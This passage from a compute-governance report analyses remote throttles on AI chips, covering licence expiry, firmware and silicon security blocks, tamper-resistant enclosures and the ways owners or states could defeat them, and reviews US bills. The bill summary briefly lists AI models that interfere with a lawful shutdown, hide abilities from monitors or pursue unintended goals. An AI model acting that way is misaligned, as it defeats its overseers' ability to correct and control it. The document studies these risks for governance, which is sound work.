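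With a dead man's switch, an owner who blocks messages slows their own chip, so they have a reason to deliver each licence. Almost any delivery method will do. Petrie suggests that owners of chips with no outside connection could email a list of device numbers to the regulator, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for licences on physical media. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that a chip can check a licence without going online. An expired licence could throttle the chip instead of shutting it off.

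The drawback of relying on expiry is delay, especially if an owner can save up licences. An owner with four unused seven-day licences could keep running for 28 days after the authority stopped issuing new ones, almost long enough to finish the 29-day training run described earlier. An authority could combine the two methods, sending orders to data centres that are online and cooperative and relying on expiry for the rest.

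### Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already sells software that slows a GPU when a licence is missing. Its virtual-GPU products let several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a GPU. By default, each virtual machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

The table shows what happened to an unlicensed machine under version 14, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. CUDA is Nvidia's platform that AI programs use to run on its chips.

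| Time since the machine started | Graphics | CUDA programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames a second | Slower |
| More than 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stop working |

This throttled AI work for most of a day and then stopped it. Nvidia's version 20 guide keeps both stages but no longer gives the frame rates or describes what happens to CUDA. A support note for the same version, Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), confirms that CUDA is still unavailable on unlicensed machines. The program Luxmark crashes as a result, which Nvidia does not consider a bug in its own software.

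Nvidia has a separate product for AI and other computing on virtual machines. Under its current terms, given in Nvidia's *Licensing*, a machine that never had a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to "an idle level". A machine that has lost contact with the licence server keeps running at full speed for seven days by default. Performance returns to normal as soon as the machine obtains a licence. Customers can also use licences tied to one machine, which do not need a continuous connection.

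This is the closest commercial precedent for a throttle triggered by an expired licence, but Nvidia enforces it in software that the customer installs and administers. For some other uses, such as running office applications on a machine without virtualisation, Nvidia relies on the contract alone, and its nvidia-smi tool lists the product as licensed even if the machine has not obtained a licence. The computing licence applies to virtual machines, so a company that trains models directly on its own chips would presumably never encounter it.

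Software enforcement may be enough for a business that wants to keep its supplier's support and avoid a lawsuit. A smuggler has neither concern, and the defeat of Nvidia's mining limit suggests that owners will remove a restriction when doing so is profitable.

Intel's On Demand programme let buyers of some server processors pay to activate features that Intel had disabled before sale, according to Byrne in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*. Ansari notes that RAND compared its own licensing scheme, which has a 1% limit, to this programme. But On Demand gave customers extra features they had asked for, so they had less reason to attack it than the owner of a throttled AI chip would.

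### A licence measured in clock ticks

Firmware can enforce a licence below the level of the driver and operating system. In the design that Petrie published in 2024, known as offline licensing, each licence is a small file with three main entries: the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock ticks. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then works as follows:

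1. When it starts, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

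Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 ticks. On an H100 running at its top clock of 1,980 MHz, that would last:

10^15 ÷ (1.98 × 10^9) = 505,000 seconds, or nearly six days

Petrie counted ticks because every chip can count them and they roughly track time in use. But the useful work done per tick depends on the job. Some decode tests on the H200 ran at most about 1% slower at 780 MHz, and at that clock the same licence would last almost 15 days. If the meter followed the core clock, an owner could therefore get more than twice as much decoding from each licence by slowing the chip. Compute-bound training would gain little, because it needs roughly the same number of ticks at any speed.

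That difference would suit an authority that wanted to avoid restricting inference, but it would also make the expiry date unpredictable. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an owner could also secretly leave chips idle to save up their allowance. A tamper-resistant real-time clock would solve both problems, though it would be one more part to protect.

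Limited permanent memory may also restrict how often licences can be renewed. Petrie proposes recording used licences securely in tiny fuses that a chip can change only once, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year working life would need licences lasting 18 days on average. The authority might then have to wait more than two weeks for a throttle to take effect.

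The firmware must also be genuine. Secure boot checks, when a chip starts, that the manufacturer signed its firmware. Rollback protection stops the chip from loading an older version, which might lack the licence check. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 has both. But a flawed version with a valid signature would be a permanent weakness on any chip that had not updated to a later one, much like the signed driver that Nvidia released by mistake in 2021.

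### Thousands of security blocks

A single licence check gives an attacker one target, so the embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 spreads the check across thousands of security blocks. Each block might control part of an adder or a switch that routes data.

A block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it lets through. While the allowance is zero, the block stops the logic it controls. An old licence is useless because its number will almost certainly never come up again, so the block needs no permanent record of past licences.

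The authority's public key is wired into each block. An attacker who read every circuit on the chip would find no secret that could help forge a licence, unlike with the performance locks described earlier.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie puts a whole block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore add at most:

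10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the transistors in an H100

Ansari considers this budget tight. Designers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that resisting physical attacks takes extra area, power and engineering effort, much of which Petrie's basic estimate leaves out. Each block would also be exposed on the chip, with no protective boundary around the whole set. Still, if each block were five times larger, the total would rise to only 2.5%.

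Licence renewal would involve a lot of messages. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but 10,000 blocks, each with a 128-bit number, would need 160 kilobytes. If every block needed its own signature, renewing 100,000 chips would take a billion signatures. An authority could not sign that many by hand with a key kept in a safe, so it would need automated signing equipment and would have to protect that equipment from theft.

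### From halting a chip to slowing it

Both of Petrie's designs are off-switches. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. They want a control that an authority can adjust gradually and that an AI model's software cannot access.

The firmware design would need only modest changes. When the meter reached zero, the firmware would limit the chip to a low clock speed instead of halting it, and would keep checking for a new licence. The limit would have to override any clock setting an administrator chose. The chip would also have to start at low speed and speed up only after checking a licence, without the 20 minutes at full speed that Nvidia allows its customers. A licence could also include a speed setting, letting the authority choose a level between normal and minimal performance.

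Security blocks would be harder to convert to throttling. When a block is halted, it can let the calculation go wrong, because nobody is supposed to use the result. A throttled chip must still produce correct answers, so a block would have to hold each operation until its turn while the surrounding circuits wait. This would require extra storage and coordination where Petrie's design needs only a switch.

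Manufacturers might avoid that problem by leaving a few cores without blocks. An H800 has 132 cores. If all but one stopped when the licence expired, the remaining core would provide about 0.8% of the chip's arithmetic speed, close to RAND's 1%. But this throttle would be unselective, because one core could probably use only a small part of the memory's bandwidth, and decode would slow severely as well.

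Throttling a chip instead of halting it creates a new weakness. An attacker who disables half the security blocks on a halted chip still has a chip that does not work. But if every core had its own blocks and a throttled chip could use whichever cores were running, each core the attacker unlocked would add speed. Partial success would then be worthwhile, which would remove much of the protection that Petrie expected from having thousands of blocks. The attacker could also measure progress on a working chip.

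As with the clock cuts described earlier, slow chips can also add up to a large amount of computing power without any tampering. The table shows the effect for compute-bound work:

| Speed without a licence | Equivalent of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 25% | 25,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 |

An owner of 100,000 chips throttled to a tenth of normal speed would still have the computing power of 10,000 chips at full speed, the amount that Petrie's design is meant to deny them. A limit of around 1% of normal speed avoids this, but it also prevents most of the ordinary work that a throttle is supposed to preserve.

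Petrie and Aarne describe the same dilemma in a proposal for a minimum level of service that no authority could revoke. The mechanism can restrict little if the minimum is too high, but the guarantee is worth almost nothing to the owner if it is too low. This fallback also creates a security problem, because the authority could not force owners to replace a flawed version.

### Guarantee processors

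A licence based on ticks cannot distinguish a large training run from a thousand small jobs. One proposed solution is a guarantee processor, a small, auditable computer that monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. It is the main part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which also includes a secure enclosure to protect the processor from tampering.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests requiring a valid licence only for computations within a certain range of sizes, rather than for all use of the chip. Small jobs could then run at full speed without permission. Applying such a rule to training would require the processors on different chips to share records, since each chip would do only a small part of the work.

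Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guarantee processor, including the AI chip itself, the memory stacks, the server's management module and the network card. They think the network card is the most promising part for an outside group to modify. It lies on the path between servers, so a guarantee processor there could inspect, encrypt or block traffic. If it encrypted its chip's messages so that only approved chips could read them, it could enforce a fixed set.

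A throttle's location determines what it can limit. A processor in the network card could limit communication between servers but could not directly slow arithmetic or NVLink traffic within a server. To cover NVLink as well, the chip would have to encrypt up to 900 gigabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take computing equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity, compared with 0.5% for encrypting traffic to the wider network.

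Licences would also keep the rules up to date. Each could specify the oldest version of the rules a chip may run, so an owner who refused an update would lose permission to use the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, to reassure owners that nothing can leak out. A diode would work with the 2024 licence design, in which a chip can receive a licence without sending anything first, but it would not be enough for the 2025 security blocks, which have to send out a new random number for every licence.

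Working hardware is still far from this design. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but they do not describe it as controlling the chip's speed. The 2026 Amodo prototype described earlier comes closer to a throttle, since it limits network traffic. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG and hardware-enforced licences as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

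### How long deployment would take

Estimates vary from months to most of a decade, mainly because some designs could work on existing chips and others require new ones.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by firmware | Three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, deployment within a year | Petrie |
| FlexHEG by firmware update or added parts | Two to four years, if it is easy to integrate | Petrie and Aarne |
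| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from frontier work | Petrie and Aarne |
| On-chip mechanisms in general | 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread | CNAS |

The third estimate allows one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become unimportant. Petrie and Aarne took the second range from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If every new chip had the mechanism and that growth continued, chips without it would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed, older chips would stay important for longer.

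By this estimate, if manufacturers began work in January 2027, the mechanism would become widespread enough to restrict frontier training sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

A firmware update is the only quick option, but the manufacturer has to write and sign it, and owners have to install it. Petrie suggests that a government could make installation a condition of buying more chips, or that the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Neither condition would persuade someone whose chips were smuggled, so those chips would need to have the mechanism when they left the factory.

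### Sealing the hardware

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine mesh of conductors in its walls, and disables the chip if they detect a breach. It needs a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off.

Companies have used tamper-resistant enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. Four devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under a US government security standard. Petrie and Aarne knew of no publicly reported successful attack on any of them, although researchers had broken the security of an older IBM device.

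AI chips are hard to enclose because they produce a lot of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective boundary. Sealing a whole rack would be simpler than sealing each chip, but repairs would require opening the enclosure. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have about a 98% chance of at least one failure that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack. A larger enclosure also has more surface to protect, and one successful breach would expose every chip inside.

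A tamper-responsive enclosure would also make the throttle less reversible, because a detected breach would destroy the chip. An expired licence would only slow the chip until a new licence arrived.

### Which protections could stop which owners

Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups, and states. The table applies those categories to the four places where a throttle could be enforced, using assessments by Ansari, by Petrie, and by Petrie and Aarne. These assessments are expert judgements, since nobody has attacked a finished AI throttle of any of these kinds.

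| Place of enforcement | Commercial firm | Well-funded private group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or other software | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Signed firmware on current chips | Fairly strong if the firmware has no serious flaw | Vulnerable to physical attack | Weak |
| Security blocks in the silicon | Strong | Uncertain, depending on the defences in each block | Individual chips vulnerable, thousands much harder |
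| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Strong | Probably strong | Probably breakable, at an unknown cost per chip |

Software is the weakest place to enforce a throttle because the chip's owner administers it. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* warns that monitoring and security measures not based in hardware can be undermined in many cheap ways.

Current chips have some hardware protection, but their makers designed it for another purpose. Nvidia's confidential computing feature protects a cloud customer's data from other users and from the cloud company's software. Nvidia states that the feature is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

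The money and time an attack requires for each additional chip matter more than whether the attack is possible. Suppose a secret project has $1 billion, the budget Petrie uses for the main threat, and buys 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each. It would have $750 million left, or $75,000 per chip, for defeating the throttle and all other expenses. If unlocking each chip took a day on specialised equipment, ten sets would take 1,000 days to unlock them all.

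Some failures could compromise many chips with almost no extra effort per chip. A flaw in the firmware could affect every chip that runs it, and a stolen signing key would let the thief issue valid licences to anyone. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. A state might also interfere with a chip's design or manufacture, which Ansari considers a more serious danger than attacks on individual chips. Inspectors could look for such changes by taking apart a sample of finished chips, although this would require many skilled people and access to the original design.

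Researchers disagree about how strong the protection against tampering has to be. O'Gara and colleagues say it may need to withstand attacks by states. Ansari argues that, for a treaty, it is enough that tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and inspections used internationally to monitor nuclear material.

Ansari's standard suits a throttle on known data centres, because an owner would have to tamper with many chips to get around the throttle in a large training run. If half the chips in a cluster showed signs of tampering, an inspector who examined five at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% did, the inspector would need to examine 300 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the tampering is always visible and that the owner lets the inspector choose the chips.

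Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone can inspect the chips. Inspectors may not know where smuggled chips are, and a state that has abandoned a treaty can refuse them entry. In both cases the throttle would have to resist tampering without the help of inspections. Petrie and Aarne think today's best enclosures probably cannot provide that level of protection against a state.

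## Reliability, hostile use and proposed laws

The harder a throttle is to remove, the harder it is for an honest owner to escape when someone imposes it by mistake or in bad faith. The case against remote controls rests on four premises:

- An attacker could seize the control and slow a country's computing.
- A fault or a lost key could slow chips that hospitals or power grids depend on.
- Buyers would turn to suppliers whose chips have no such control.
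- The authority that lawfully holds the control could abuse it.

Nvidia, the best-known critic, aimed its objections at off-switches. Some of them lose force when the chip keeps running, but others do not.

### Kill switches, tracking and what each side has said

In late July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. The meeting covered US efforts to track chips and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that China's internet regulator also demanded documents about a backdoor it said the H20 contained.

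Nvidia replied in August with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips whose keys officials could obtain. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia warned that kill switches and backdoors would create security risks and undermine trust, and said it preferred software that users control.

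Nvidia's post is about controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge or consent. A throttle that the manufacturer disclosed to every buyer would not be secret and would not switch the chip off. But Nvidia also objected to hard-coded controls at a single point, and that objection applies to a throttle.

Nvidia has been more willing to help locate chips. By December 2025 it had developed a way to verify where its processors were, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia to Track Chips Amid Smuggling Allegations to China* (2025), which cited Reuters. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. The statement does not mention kill switches or throttling.

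In an account MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the location requirements of the Chip Security Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

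Foster supports the bill, and no one has publicly confirmed his account. It is plausible, though, because Nvidia had already built location software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling such software "technically feasible to develop". None of this is evidence that Nvidia could build a secure throttle. A chip can help show its location by answering a signal, but a throttle has to stop the owner from controlling the chip's speed.

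*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports a later Chinese denial, which concerned alleged espionage rather than the features of Nvidia's chips. US officials had accused a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny over possible chip diversion, of links to Chinese intelligence.

### If an attacker gained control

What an attacker could do depends on whether the throttle works by orders or by expiring licences.

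| The attacker's action | Throttle that works by orders | Throttle that works by licences |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the signing key | Can slow every chip that an order reaches | Can keep chips at full speed, but cannot slow them |
| Disables the authority's signing equipment | Chips stay at their current speed | Chips slow as their last licences expire |

A hostile state that wanted to slow another country's computing would try to get the key in an order-based system. In a licensing system, it would try to stop the authority from issuing licences, which would take longer to work and might give the victim time to repair the equipment.

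A mild throttle would do less damage than a shutdown. At a quarter of the normal clock speed, decode that depends little on the clock would run at about 77% of its usual speed. A service that normally used 60% of its capacity could still answer everyone, but one that used 90% would receive 17% more requests than it could handle, and its queue would grow until users gave up. A limit of 1% would be almost as damaging to the victim as a shutdown.

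Dividing the keys among several organisations would make an attack harder. Suppose five organisations each hold one key, and an order needs three signatures. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts were independent, an attacker would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting three that year. The real chance would be higher if all five organisations used the same equipment, since one flaw could expose every key.

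The same arrangement would help if some keys were lost. If each organisation had a 5% chance of being unable to sign, at least three of the five would be available 99.9% of the time. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but the authority would be unable to sign 23% of the time, which could be more dangerous than theft for a licensing system.

A delay would help against forged orders. If chips warned their owners three days before slowing down, the authority could notice the forgery and cancel it with a separate key. As with licence expiry, the wait would matter little in a month-long training run but would be too long to stop a misbehaving AI agent.

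A guaranteed minimum speed would limit the damage an attacker could do, whichever keys they had stolen. The manufacturer would have to build the minimum into the chip's circuits, because an attacker who could sign new firmware could remove one set in firmware. The drawback is that someone who owned many chips could still combine them to train a model, even with each chip slowed.

### Hospitals, power grids and lost keys

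Nvidia's post lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars among the machines that contain its GPUs. Much of this equipment has its own chips, and frontier training needs data-centre chips in bulk, so an authority could exempt the equipment from throttling. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says a draft of the Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data close to where they collect it. The exclusion would not protect a hospital or grid operator that rented data-centre chips from a cloud company.

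How much a throttle would hurt these users depends on their deadlines. If a hospital's computer normally took one minute to turn scanner readings into an image, a fourfold slowdown would make it take four. Patients would wait longer, but doctors would still get the image, whereas an off-switch would leave them without one. A radar system may have to process each set of readings before the next arrives. If a set arrived every 100 milliseconds and compute-bound processing took 60, halving the clock speed would increase the processing time to 120 milliseconds, and the system would fall further behind with every set.

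For such work, a throttle could be worse than an off-switch. Staff know they need the backup when a system shuts down, but they may not switch to it if results still arrive, only late.

Renewing licences early could prevent many accidental slowdowns. Suppose licences last seven days and expire on staggered dates. If every chip renewed at the last moment, a two-day failure at the authority would throttle about 29% of them. If chips always renewed with at least three days left, the same failure would throttle none, but a deliberate throttle would take at least three days to work.

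A permanently lost signing key would be much more serious. Petrie's security blocks have the matching public key wired into them, so the authority could not send out a replacement, and every chip's permission would eventually run out. Off-switches would then make all the chips useless, while throttles would leave them running at minimum speed. This is the clearest case in which slowing chips does less harm than shutting them off. The authority could reduce the risk by having the manufacturer build in a second public key and by storing the matching private key elsewhere.

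The manufacturer could also make a chip return to full speed whenever something failed. That would protect hospitals, but a smuggler could easily escape the limits by causing a failure. Long licences for essential services have a similar weakness, since chips with those licences would be the most attractive to steal.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The main evidence that buyers would switch suppliers comes from China. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would hold 50% of the Chinese AI-chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. For older kinds of chips, CSIS attributes the switch to fear of new export controls, pressure from the Chinese government and the improving quality of domestic products. Because there are several causes, the figures cannot show how many sales a supplier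 would lose because of a throttle. However, Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggests that suspicion alone can harm a supplier.

Chips that can be throttled remotely would probably be only slightly easier to sell than chips that can be shut off. If a buyer saw a 5% chance that someone would cut its chips to a quarter of their speed for their whole working life, it would expect to get 96% of the computing it paid for on average, compared with 95% if the risk were a complete shutdown. By that measure, a rival's chip with half the performance for the same price would be a worse deal either way. But an army or a government would care less about the average than about losing most of its computing in a crisis.

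Buyers might accept a throttle if it let them buy chips they otherwise could not. The findings in the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggest that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. This trade would work best with allies that have few other suppliers. If buyers switched to another supplier, the authority would lose influence over the chips it wanted to control.

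### Abuse by the authority

A government that could slow foreign chips might use that power in a trade dispute, or to favour its own companies. Newsroom America reported a similar dispute over Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in November 2026 that limits on the network were hampering his country's drone defences, while SpaceX denied throttling it.

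Throttling is in some ways easier to abuse than an off-switch. Operators would notice a shutdown, but they might mistake a 10% slowdown for overheating or a faulty cable. Officials might also use throttling more readily because it does less visible damage.

Abuse would be easier to prove if each chip gave its owner a copy of every signed order the chip obeys. This would work less well for licences, because an authority could punish an owner by not sending one and blaming a technical fault. Giving the buyer's government one of the signing keys would help only if the authority could not act without it, but then that government could also block a justified slowdown. A guaranteed minimum speed would limit the harm without anyone having to prove bad faith.

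### The AI Kill Switch Act

US lawmakers have proposed legal limits on a related power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a very large AI model causes or threatens serious harm. Lieu's draft for the U.S. House of Representatives, dated 13 July, sets three main thresholds:

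- **Model:** its development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- **Company:** it offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
- **Incident:** the model unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

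The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would cost about $139 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, so the bill would cover the finished model. DeepSeek-V3, at $5.6 million, would be far below the bill's cost threshold.

In consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action after an incident. The draft lists three actions for such orders: stopping inference, cutting off some or all users and shutting the model down. Throttling appears in a separate list of graduated measures that officials must consider when they write the rules. However, the list for orders is not exhaustive, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the power includes a slowdown.

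The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of fines would equal the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

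The bill applies to the developer's service, not to the chip. The German broadcaster DW explained that a company would disable or throttle its own technical processes, with no physical switch. The power would therefore not extend to smuggled chips or to a stolen model running on someone else's computers. It would also not cover a company that had yet to offer such a model to anyone, and the bill's list of actions does not mention training.

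This approach avoids some dangers of a throttle built into chips. No single key would work on every company's systems, so an attacker would have to break into each company or deceive its staff. The risk to essential services remains because many organisations may depend on one model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised about businesses. The draft requires officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and one of its graduated measures is moving such work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A slowdown would give customers more time to make that move than a shutdown.

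### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act covers hardware, but its purpose is to find diverted chips. The May 2025 version defined a "chip security mechanism" as almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure, which would not by itself rule out a throttle. According to CSIS, though, the draft it examined avoided mandatory kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left throttling to a feasibility study.

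Later versions of the Chip Security Act included more detail on how to check on chips. A draft before the U.S. Congress in July 2025 gave periodic on-site audits as an example. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

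The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from the act becoming law to require a mechanism that can verify whether exported chips have been diverted (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose inspections, signals that check a chip's location, or another method. Exporters would have to report chips whose location the mechanism could not confirm, including cases of apparent tampering.

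A study of stronger mechanisms would be due within two years, and the department could then take up to two more years to require any it judged appropriate. If the act became law on those terms in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, but stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection and that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

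The act gained support in early December. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his backing for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and could go to a House vote that week, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

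They also quoted Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These licences would be legal permits to use chips remotely, presumably by renting them over the internet, and are unrelated to the signed messages that would keep a throttled chip at full speed. The chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe concern exports, tracking and chipmaking equipment, and none of them would slow a chip.

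Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America. The licence would be checked before a chip could connect. In May 2025 he described a plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. Both proposals are closer to an off-switch than a throttle, although a manufacturer could use the same licence check to set a lower speed.

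### Slowing chips under a treaty

Under a treaty, each country would want its rivals' chips slowed without giving those rivals power over its own. Scher and Thiergart designed their limits on the links between groups of chips for such an agreement. Countries could keep serving AI models to their citizens and businesses while inspectors checked that the slow links were still in place.

Someone has to move the physical switch by hand, so a foreign attacker could not use it to slow a country's computing. If the host government openly returned the switch to full speed, other countries would have about 29 days before that government could finish the training run on 100,000 H100s described earlier, and less if it had more or faster chips.

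Licences would make it harder for a government to leave the agreement, but the two sides would have to decide who signs them. If either side's signature were enough, each could license its own chips and ignore the treaty. If every licence needed both signatures, either side could slow the other's computing by refusing to sign. A neutral body could hold a third signing key, and any two of the three keys would be enough to issue a licence. Neither country could then act alone, but the neutral body would decide every dispute, so both sides would have to trust it.

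The guaranteed minimum service that Petrie and Aarne describe could make this easier to accept, because a country would know how much computing it would keep if the agreement collapsed. But a minimum low enough to satisfy its rivals, such as 1%, would give the country very little protection. A minimum speed for each chip, combined with a strict limit on the links between groups of chips, might suit both sides better, because a hospital or a small company could keep most of its computing while large training runs stayed slow.
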